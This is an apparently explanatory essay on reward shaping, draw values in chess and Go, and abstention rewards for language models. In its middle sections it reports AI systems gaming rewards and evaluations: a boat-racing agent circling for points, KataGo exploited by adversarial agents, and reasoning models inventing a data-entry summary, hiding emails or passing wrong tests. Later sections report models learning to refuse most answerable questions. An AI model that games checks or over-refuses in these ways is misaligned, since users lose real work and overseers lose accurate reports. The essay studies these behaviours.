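Some designers leave the final potential in on purpose. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) consider tasks that give a reward only at a goal. If the final potential is 0, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, including those that nearly reached it. Cipollone and colleagues therefore keep the final potential and train two learners on the same experience. One receives the distorted rewards and chooses the actions, while the other receives only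 the original rewards and provides the final policy.

A chess version of the method could use material to choose training moves while a second learner trains the final policy on results alone. Cipollone and colleagues prove that the second learner finds the best policy as experience grows, but only for algorithms that can learn from another policy's actions and keep trying every action. They did not test the method on board games.

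The potential doesn't have to be fixed in advance either. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on an earlier result that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes during training, so a designer could replace piece values with a better evaluation as one becomes available. Modern training systems complicate this by storing experience, bootstrapping and rescaling rewards. Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines when the guarantees still hold under these conditions. Stored games are a difficulty because their shaping rewards may come from an old potential.

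### KnightCap started from piece values

The best evidence for using material as a starting estimate comes from KnightCap, a chess program that learned by playing on an internet chess server. In *Learning To Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2001) set every coefficient in KnightCap's evaluation function to zero except the piece values: 1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen. After 25 games without learning, KnightCap's rating was about 1650, roughly that of a decent club player.

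The team then switched on learning. Before each move, KnightCap searched ahead and recorded its evaluation of the position at the end of the best line it found. After the game, it adjusted its coefficients to bring each evaluation closer to the later ones and the last evaluation closer to the result. The result counted as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and KnightCap received no reward for material.

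KnightCap reached a rating of 2150, the level of a human master, after 308 games in three days. Another paper by the same team, *TDLeaf(lambda)*, gives the final rating as 2100, a difference no larger than the ratings' standard deviation of about 50. Two repeats of the experiment reached a similar level, although one took nearly twice as many games.

To test how much the piece values had helped, Baxter and colleagues also started KnightCap with every coefficient equal to one pawn. In the best of three attempts, its rating rose from about 1250 to only about 1550 after more than 1,000 games. Sensible piece values therefore helped far more than the 400 points they added at the start would suggest. They also put the program close to many better settings, which it could find from relatively few results.

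Part of the improvement came from the opponents. Players on the server prefer opponents of their own strength, so KnightCap played stronger opponents as it improved, and those games reached positions that it evaluated incorrectly. When a copy with the same piece values learned from 600 games against itself, it scored only 11% in a 100-game match against the version trained on the server.

During training, KnightCap also ignored any increase in its evaluation caused by an opponent's move it had not predicted. Otherwise it would have learned to rely on opponents' blunders.

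A designer with enough games does not need to supply piece values, because a program can learn them from results. Baxter and colleagues describe an experiment by Beal and Smith in which a program that evaluated only material played about 2,000 games against itself. It learned values at least as good as the usual 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9.

### Material in place of the result

The value of material as a complete training target is harder to judge, and the most direct comparison is small. *TDDE19* (Lothian, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of a reduced AlphaZero that seven students built for a university course. One learned to predict the game's result from each position. The other learned to predict the current difference in material, so it searched for ways to win pieces.

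Each version then played three games against a member of the group whose online rating was about 800. The material version won all three and the result version lost all three. Lothian and colleagues also tested both versions against Stockfish at settings as weak as 1350, and both lost every game.

The material version took pieces whenever it could, even when this caused trouble later, and it was bad at giving checkmate. In the third game it already had a queen and a rook against a king and a pawn, but it promoted another pawn before finishing the game on move 61.

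Three games against one weak player don't prove much, but the result has a plausible explanation. The students' program played about 100,000 training games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million. With so few games, the final result is a poor guide to which of a player's moves were good, while a change in material follows soon after the move that caused it. Material can therefore be the better target for a beginner with little computing power. With more training, I expect the final result to become the better target, because even perfect predictions of material don't distinguish a won endgame from a drawn one.

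### Dense rewards for language models

A reward is *dense* if the agent gets useful feedback often, and *sparse* if most of the agent's attempts earn nothing. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared dense and sparse rewards on chess puzzles. They trained three language models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 19,200 positions and their correct moves.

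The sparse reward was 1 for the correct move and 0 for any other. The dense reward was a separate chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move. This estimate is a much better proxy than material. The network had learned from 15 billion moves rated by Stockfish, and it solved 95.4% of the puzzles by itself.

Dense rewards generally produced better models. With sparse rewards, two of the three models failed to learn at all. The training method compares several answers to the same puzzle, so sparse rewards provide no learning signal when every answer is wrong, just as when every game in a group is drawn. Dense rewards can still score a harmless wrong move higher than one that loses the queen.

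But all the models levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved, while chess models rated 1800 solve 66.5%. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the models' lack of chess knowledge. When they gave the models a position and up to five moves and asked for the resulting position, none ever answered correctly. Fine-tuning two of the models on 1,000 examples of reasoning from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, did not raise the limit.

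These results come from small models, and they don't show how dense rewards affect draws, since the puzzles all lead to a tactical win. Each training example ends after one move, so the agent cannot collect the reward repeatedly. If a designer gave the same reward on every move of a complete game, an agent with a 90% chance of winning could gain 9 extra points by delaying checkmate for ten moves. Rewarding the change in winning chances, as in potential-based shaping, would avoid this.

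### Winning by more points in Go

If a Go program learns only from wins and losses, its objective values two moves equally when both win 99% of the time, even if one keeps ten more points. AlphaGo often gave up points this way in games it was winning. Such programs are therefore poor guides for people who want to know the best move.

KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, therefore adds a term for the score. Its search looks for moves that maximise

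±1 + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first part is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second part, x is the final lead in points, b is the width of the board and c sets how much the score matters. The curve is steepest around x₀, the final lead that KataGo predicts when the search begins, and flattens out on both sides. Because x₀ moves with the predicted lead, a few points still matter when one side is far ahead.

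Suppose c is 0.3 and KataGo predicts a 30-point win on a 19-by-19 board, but a careless move would reduce the margin to 20. The score term for that move is about −0.09, so KataGo avoids it even if it would win 99% of the time with or without the mistake. When it is losing, KataGo likewise keeps defending its points instead of trying long-shot tricks. Wu wanted this behavior for reviewing human games and for handicap games, in which one player starts with extra stones.

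The score term can lead KataGo to accept a lower chance of winning for a larger margin. With the same numbers, a move that wins 95% of the time by 30 points is worth 0.90, and one that wins 99% of the time by 20 points is worth about 0.89, so KataGo would prefer the first. With a smaller c, it would give up less of its winning chance for the same extra points.

The score term is still safer than a bonus for material in chess. In Go the score decides the result, so x is positive for every win, 0 for a draw and negative for every loss. The score term increases with x, so it is always larger for a win than for a draw. But in chess a player can have more material and still draw or lose.

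KataGo also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each part of the board. Wu found that training was slower without these predictions, which let the network learn more from each game than it could from the result alone. The designer of a chess agent could have the network predict material in the same way, without rewarding the agent for material.

### Rewards that pay for delay

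*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case of an agent misled by points. OpenAI trained the agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and used the game's score as the reward. People play to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course.

In an example of what researchers now call reward hacking, the agent in a boat race found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but it still scored about 20% more than human players on average without needing to finish.

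Going in circles increased the agent's score because it kept every point and the targets reappeared. Under potential-based shaping without a discount, the shaping rewards around any closed loop add up to zero, so repeating the loop adds no shaping reward.

Chess has fewer loops of this kind because captured pieces stay off the board, but a poorly designed reward can still encourage delay. Suppose the designer gives the agent 0.05 times its material lead on every move, rather than only when the lead changes. An agent a queen ahead then receives 0.45 points per move. Even if it could checkmate immediately for 1 point, it would get more reward by shuffling its pieces for 50 moves, collecting 22.5 points and letting the game end in a draw.

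A proxy does harm when it changes how finished games rank or rewards the agent for delay. A designer can check for both problems by adding up all the rewards in a complete game and subtracting the reward for the result. If the remainder is the same for every game from a given starting position, the proxy is safe. If it depends on the pieces left on the final board, some draws will earn more reward than others. If it grows with the number of moves, a winning agent has a reason not to finish the game.

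## Telling a legitimate draw from an exploit

When an agent draws in an unexpected way, the designer has to decide whether to accept the result, fix the program or change the objective. More generally, training an agent on one reward function can make it worse as measured by another.

### Two objectives that disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average return of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its average return under another. The two reward functions are *hackable* if the agent has two possible policies, π and π′, for which

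J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The reward functions then rank these two policies in opposite orders. If the agent trains on the first but the designer cares about the second, switching from π to π′ earns more reward but gives a worse result.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It gives no points for the kitchen, but it never scores a set of clean rooms above one that the owner values more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

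Two draw values can likewise produce opposite rankings. The safe line from earlier is better than the sharp line when a draw is worth ½ but worse when it is worth ⅓, so this pair of objectives is hackable.

The main theorem applies when an agent may learn any policy, including one that chooses moves at random. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of the functions gives every policy the same value.

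Suppose a game has a single move, in which the agent chooses a certain win, a certain draw or a certain loss. If the agent must always make the same choice, it has three policies. They are worth 1, 0 and 0 under wins-only scoring, and 1, ½ and 0 if a draw counts as ½. Wins-only scoring treats a draw and a loss alike, but it doesn't reverse the ranking of any two policies, so the two scoring rules are unhackable as a pair.

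An agent that can choose at random might have a policy that wins 15% of the time and otherwise loses. That policy is worth 0.15 under both objectives. A certain draw is worth 0 under wins-only scoring and 0.5 under the other objective, so the policy ranks above the draw under the first and below it under the second. The same reversal can occur with any two different draw values. If they are 0.49 and 0.50, a policy that wins 49.5% of the time and otherwise loses is better than a certain draw under the first and worse under the second.

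Skalse and colleagues also show that considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help. But if the agent has a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward in more than scale, as wins-only scoring did with three policies.

This theorem shows only that a reversal exists. Training may never reach it, and it may be tiny. In the example with 0.49 and 0.50, a designer who wanted 0.50 would lose only 0.005 points per game. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts harmless reversals. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on a reward for clean dishes and very well by human standards, but designers don't need to worry about a robot learning to do that.

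*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the agent the designer already has. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose a draw is truly worth ½, but the designer trains with ⅓ and gets an agent that plays the sharp line, whose true value is 0.50. This counts as hacking if the old agent played the safe line, worth 0.525, but not if the old agent averaged 0.45, because the new agent is then an improvement.

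Both definitions compare two complete reward functions, but neither determines which one is right. Skalse and colleagues' definition is symmetric, so if ⅓ is a hackable proxy for ½, then ½ is also a hackable proxy for ⅓. When an agent gets a strange draw, though, the designer often has only the written objective and a feeling that something is wrong with it.

### Three questions for a doubtful draw

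In practice, the designer can look at the game itself and ask:

- Did the agent reach the draw by moves that the rules allow?
- Do the rules deliberately provide for this ending?
- Would the designer still accept the result after seeing how it came about?

The agent that named an occupied square in tic-tac-toe fails on all three counts, which makes it clearer than most doubtful cases. The move was illegal, the program recorded a draw only because nobody had anticipated such a move, and the designer would reject the result.

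Hindsight can distort the answer to the last question, since a designer who hoped for a win may call any draw an exploit. It helps to imagine the players reversed. If the designer would have accepted the draw when the opponent used it to avoid a loss, they should accept it from the agent too.

A surprising draw isn't necessarily an exploit, either. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of unexpected behaviour by learning programs, some admirable and some not. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, although players normally make that kind of move on the third or fourth. Shocked Go players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. The move was legal and good, and Go players now study it. Dharna and colleagues point out that the same optimisation process also produces solutions that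 satisfy a task as written but violate its intent.

### A queen sacrifice and a paused game

Singh and colleagues' study of language models that write and revise their own chess tools includes a game that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 drew with Black against a weakened Stockfish. The model had written a chess engine and, by round 19, had made the engine's value for a draw depend on the position. The engine valued a draw at 120 in its own favour when it was at least 250 centipawns behind, and at 90 against itself when it was at least 250 ahead. The model wrote in its notes that it made this change because, in three training games, it had saved half a point from a losing position by repeating moves.

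On moves 51 and 52, the engine again tried to repeat moves but failed. By move 60 its evaluation was 663 centipawns in White's favor. On move 61 it captured on g2 with its queen, giving check. White's king took the queen, which left Black with no legal move but not in check. The game was therefore drawn by stalemate, and the engine scored 0.5 instead of 0.

This draw is legitimate, even though giving away a queen when already losing looks odd. The capture was legal, the Laws of Chess make stalemate a draw, and a designer who wants the agent to defend lost positions should welcome the result. The engine's assessment went from −663 to a draw after White's 61st move, so that move was probably a blunder. Exploiting an opponent's blunder is an ordinary part of chess, unlike exploiting a bug in the program that keeps score.

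The special draw value made no difference to that move, because an engine that values a draw at 0 would also choose a draw over being 663 centipawns behind. It could do harm in a closer decision. If the engine had been 250 behind and White had then blundered, giving it an advantage of 100, it would still have chosen a repetition, which it valued at 120. That would be a mistake, but the draw would still be legitimate.

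A well-known Tetris program avoided defeat by pausing the game forever when it was about to lose. Tetris has no draws. Blocks keep falling until they pile up to the top of the screen and the player loses. If the agent's only reward is −1 for a loss, its return is 0 if the game stays paused and −1 if the game continues.

The Tetris program that avoided losing by pausing forever did nothing illegal, since any player may press the pause button. But the rules provide the pause as a break in the game, not an ending, and the designer would not accept a program that never resumes play. A chess player who gives perpetual check also avoids losing by making the game go on indefinitely, but this is a draw because the Laws of Chess include rules on repetition. A designer who wanted an endless pause to count as a draw in Tetris would need to add a similar rule.

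Changing the value of a draw would not have helped with Tetris, because the paused game never ended. The designer could remove the pause button, or keep a clock running during a pause and score a loss when it runs out.

### Draws that both players want

Players agree to most draws in chess, sometimes after very little play. Before the last game of a qualifying match in 1977, Viktor Korchnoi led Tigran Petrosian by a point and needed only a draw to advance. In that game he reached a winning position but offered a draw after 40 moves. A draw was worth as much to him as a win, so his draw value was 1, and he had no reason to risk a mistake by playing on.

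Players can also arrange draws in advance. In 1962, eight players met in Curaçao to decide who would challenge the world champion. Three Soviet players, Petrosian, Paul Keres and Efim Geller, drew all twelve of their games against one another. The games were short, averaging 19 moves, and there is good evidence that the three had agreed to this. Each saved energy for the other opponents, and Petrosian went on to win the tournament and then the world title.

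The economists Charles Moul and John Nye tested a broader accusation, that Soviet players of this period drew with one another to improve the chances of a Soviet winner. They found that results from international qualifying tournaments and Soviet championships fitted collusion better than competition. A statistical study like this can show that a group of players drew more often than their strength explains, but not that they arranged any particular game, since two evenly matched grandmasters often draw even when both are trying to win.

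These draws pass the first two tests because the moves were legal and the rules deliberately let players agree to a draw. Whether they are acceptable depends on what the organiser wants from the tournament. Korchnoi's draw harmed nobody, because only he and Petrosian were competing for the place. In Curaçao, the other five players were at a disadvantage because three of their rivals had rested.

Organisers have found it hard to separate agreed draws from other draws. In 1962, FIDE banned draws by agreement before move 30, with both players to lose the game if they broke the rule, and it tried to strengthen the ban the following year. Players got round the ban by repeating moves on purpose, and FIDE dropped it in 1964. Some later tournaments have forbidden draws by agreement altogether, but players can still draw by repeating moves.

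Two copies of a learning agent could draw early on purpose if the objective rewarded it. Suppose a chess win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the designer subtracts 0.006 for each of a player's moves to discourage long games. Two equal copies that each make 80 moves average −0.48. If they can agree to a draw after one move each, both get −0.006. If the designer removes draw offers, they can still draw by moving their knights out and back until the starting position has occurred three times. That takes four moves each, so both get −0.024.

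The objective in this example is at fault, because both copies gain by not playing. AlphaZero's scoring doesn't penalize moves, and anything one side gains the other loses, so two copies have no reason to cooperate. A designer who sees many very short draws should look for a reward that both players can collect, or a penalty that both can avoid, before lowering the draw value.

### The Go program that passed too early

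The best-documented dispute over whether a result was legitimate concerns a win in Go, but it raises the same questions as a disputed draw. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an agent solely to beat KataGo. It trained against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, so it learned KataGo's weaknesses. This took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

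The agent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Its strategy loses to human amateurs. The agent secured a small territory in one corner, let KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scattered weak stones there. KataGo could have captured them but passed instead, because it predicted a win. The agent then passed too, which ended the game.

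KataGo lost because of the scoring rules. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, an empty area counts for a player only if no opposing stones touch it. The agent's scattered stones therefore kept most of KataGo's territory from counting, while the agent's corner counted in full. Two human players would normally have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won easily.

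Critics objected that the agent had won through a technicality. Even the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, concedes that when KataGo predicted a win, "in a way, it's right". In the LessWrong discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, one commenter points out that KataGo trained with modified rules that don't require it to capture dead stones inside its own territory. The modified and unmodified rules lead to the same play and scores except in decisions about when to pass, and the attack depended on such a decision.

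Wang and colleagues reply that they used the modified rules. These remove dead stones automatically, but only where the surrounding group is certain to survive even if its owner passes for the rest of the game. KataGo's territory was not yet that secure. It lost under scoring rules that its network receives as an input and had seen in training at least as often as any other set. KataGo's option to pass early as a courtesy to human opponents, which some people had blamed for the result, was switched off.

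I think both sides are right about different things. The agent made legal moves, and the rules are designed to end the game after two passes and score the board as it stands. If KataGo's task is to win under these rules, passing was a blunder and the loss was fair. But many people use KataGo to study human games, where the players agree on which stones are dead, and they learn little from this loss about how well it plays.

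The researchers also seem to have ranked this way of winning below others. They changed KataGo so that it could not pass while a pass might still affect the result, which *Adversarial policies in Go* says was meant to force the agent to learn "a more interesting attack". The agent then lost all 1,000 of its games. The researchers repaired the program and left the reward for a win unchanged, which is usually the right response to an exploit.

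The new attack is the stronger part of their reply, because it doesn't depend on how anyone scores dead stones. The agent gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually predicts a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, and often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the capture. The agent won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It also won 95.7% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting that already makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

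One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

This attack supports the broader claim that KataGo has serious weaknesses, though it doesn't change what people should think of the passing games. The weakness it exploits was also much harder to repair. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about one in a thousand of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacking agent soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against one of the improved networks, which searched 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially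 robust?* (2024) describes another round of training and attack, in which a new version of the attack won 56% of games even though KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

A designer can test whether an unexpected result comes from a gap in the rules by closing the gap and retraining the agent. If the agent can no longer get the result, the result depended on the gap. If the agent gets the result in another way, the opponent has a weakness that better rules will not remove.

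### Specification gaming by reasoning models

Language models can also score well in ways that nobody intended. Researchers often call this *specification gaming*, a term that covers exploits. For example, some models that were told to beat a chess engine altered the game instead of playing it.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured how often specification gaming occurs in eight settings. They counted an action as gaming if it scored highly on the stated evaluation but was not what the developers or users intended.

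| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a feedback link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong result |
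| Coding, hard problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a harmful action because it earns a high reward |

The data-entry setting is the closest to the faulty tic-tac-toe program. The model has to complete several tasks, including summarising an article that is missing. A program checks only that the answer is in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program's code and then made up a summary. The software allowed this, but the check was never meant to reward a made-up summary, and no user would accept one.

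The coding settings are harder to judge because a programmer whose tests contain a mistake might still want the code to pass them, for instance if other software relies on the mistaken behaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings may be ambiguous in ways they missed. They find it somewhat reassuring that in most settings at least one model rarely games the evaluation.

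Every leading model in the study gamed the evaluation at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models are no longer the newest, so the ranking may not hold for their successors.

The more lasting result is that models gamed the evaluation more often after being trained to reason. This training uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem before answering, usually on mathematics and code that a program can check. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four openly available models before and after such training, and the rate of gaming rose in all four, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a rise of 170% would take a model from gaming 10% of the time to 27%.

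The smallest increase came from the OLMo pair, in which the earlier model had already learned from examples of reasoning. The next smallest, 56%, came from DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Across the four pairs, the rate rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. That fits the idea that models learn habits from the tasks they train on, although the researchers could not inspect how most of the tested models were trained.

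Part of the increase may come from the models becoming more capable. Before reasoning training, they often made too little progress on complicated tasks such as data entry to game them. Giving a trained model more room to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming.

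If a model games a task because it finds no other way to avoid failing, offering an acceptable result short of success might make gaming less likely. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried something similar in the three settings where the task is impossible to do properly, telling the model that it could skip a task it couldn't solve or end the attempt with a special command.

Gaming fell sharply for the models from OpenAI and xAI, but stayed about the same or rose slightly for the rest. The option worked best for data entry, where the rate fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. It was less effective in the coding settings. Explicitly telling models not to use the particular trick reduced gaming in all of them except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. However, a designer can give that instruction only after discovering the trick.

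This experiment tests the effect of giving models permission to stop, not the effect of assigning a value to a draw. The prompt did not give the fallback a score between success and failure, so a model could still assume that stopping counted as a failure. To test the effect of a draw's value directly, a researcher could give models a game they can draw but not win, tell some that a draw is worth half a point and others that it is worth nothing, and compare how often each group tampers with the game.

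## Outcomes between success and failure in language-model tasks

Most tests for language models have no equivalent of a draw. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Under this wins-only scoring, a model that lacks the answer loses no points by making one up, just as the tic-tac-toe player lost none by failing to block.

Researchers call it *abstention* when a model declines to answer or reports that it cannot do a task. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) surveyed ten popular benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its marking scheme may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

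On a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with probability q of being right scores q on average, and abstaining scores 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever q is above 0. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Even a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on such a test it has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

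### A penalty that sets a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and scoring three outcomes:

- right answer: +1
- abstention: 0
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t)

A model that answers with probability q of being right then expects

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above 0, the score for abstaining, only when q, the model's probability of being right, is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper lists it as 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 80% likely to be right, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain.

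Abstaining is worth t on a scale where a wrong answer is worth 0 and a right answer is worth 1, so t is the indifference probability from earlier sections. Right-or-wrong grading sets t to 0.

A designer can also choose the penalty for a wrong answer first. If the penalty is λ, the confidence threshold for answering is λ/(1 + λ). *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to thresholds of 50% and about 99%.

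### Training with three rewards

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. The table gives Llama's results on CRAG, in percent, when it could also read retrieved documents.

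| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
| Reward for right answers only | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

R-Tuning is an older method that trains a model to imitate "I don't know" on questions it cannot answer. Under the reward that favored only right answers, abstentions and errors both scored −1, and the model almost stopped abstaining. That model gave the most right answers, but also twice as many wrong ones as TruthRL. On these figures, it is better than TruthRL only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.18 times the reward for a right one.

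Wei and colleagues also tested the models on three other question sets. With documents, Llama's average error rate over all four sets fell from 54.1% to 18.8%, and its accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. Without documents, its error rate fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, but its accuracy also fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%, so nearly all of the improvement came from abstaining on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

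Another of their experiments is close to a test of the draw value. They changed only the reward for abstaining and trained Llama again.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent draw value | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The model abstained more often when the reward for abstaining was higher. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward, because it gives the largest margin of right answers over wrong ones. But that measure also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth 0.5 to the user, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher than the one trained with 0, 51.6 to 49.2. The case against −0.5 is stronger, because the model trained with 0 scores higher than the one trained with −0.5 even when each abstention is scored as −0.5.

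### When a model stops answering

Models can also learn to abstain too often. When Wei and colleagues tried R-Tuning on grade-school mathematics, Llama declined 91.3% of the problems, although it had solved 83.0% before R-Tuning. The TruthRL model declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

Training with a penalty for errors can cause the same failure. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything would score below 0. On 500 other questions of the kind it usually got right, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

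Errors on the hard questions caused the collapse by lowering the model's general tendency to answer, which also governs the easy questions. Once the model hardly ever answers, its training samples contain almost no right answers that could reverse the change. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones in all three repeats. A designer could easily miss the collapse, because the average reward rises towards 0 as the model stops answering.

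Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. In a group of one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. In such groups, training encourages any answer more than 50% likely to be right, even if the designer chose a penalty of 9 to require 90%.

Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided abstention collapse because its penalty was only 1 and its data may have made answering gain points on average. This can't fully explain the result, because answering initially lost points for Qwen on CRAG without documents, where it got 30.6% of the questions right and 48.1% wrong, yet it still answered about a third of them after TruthRL training. *KARL* (2026) also reports abstention collapse with the same three rewards, so a penalty of 1 doesn't always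 prevent it.

The size of the penalty matters, though. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics problems, of which it initially solved 70.1%. The model kept answering when the penalty was about 3, but answered at most 3% of the test problems when it was about 9. The higher penalty corresponds to a threshold of 90%, so the model should have declined to answer only when it was less than 90% likely to be right.

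For a model that answers everything, the break-even penalty is p/(1 − p), where p is its average accuracy. Here that is about 2.3, so the run with a penalty of 3 started with a slightly negative average reward, but its training did not collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with generous rewards for attempts and cutting them as the model improves. For mathematics problems, this would mean starting with a low penalty and raising it later, but they tested the schedule only on logic puzzles.

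*TIAR* (2026) instead proposes a reward for abstaining that varies with difficulty and equals the loss the model avoids minus the gain it gives up. If a share p of the model's attempts at a question are right, the reward is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Abstaining then earns 0.8 on a question the model gets right 10% of the time and −0.8 on one it gets right 90% of the time. Answering is worth 2p − 1, so it is still the better choice only when p is above 50%, but the difference between the right and wrong decision doubles.

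Che and colleagues' own remedy is to take abstention out of training. The model always answers and also reports a confidence c, and the designer applies the threshold only when people use the model. This resembles a chess engine that predicts wins, draws and losses separately and applies the draw value during play. With Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

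The squared term gives the highest average reward when c equals the true chance of being right. Used alone, it would also give the model an incentive to answer wrongly. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 would average 0.79 from this part of the reward, but it could get 1 by always answering wrongly with a confidence of 0. The term 2Y removes this incentive.

With this reward, the share of easier questions that cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Che and colleagues measured confidence from the model's internal activations, so they did not test whether confidence stated in the model's written output would work as well.

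*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty gives only one balance between accuracy and the share of questions answered, so a threshold stated in the prompt would be more convenient. But training a model to follow such a threshold can fail. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training included a random threshold in every question, but the refusal rate afterward hardly depended on the threshold. Google's Gemma 27B did better in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). By default it abstained when its confidence was below about 39%, and it abstained more often when instructed to use a higher threshold, though it gave its own confidence too little weight.

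### Tasks that nobody can complete

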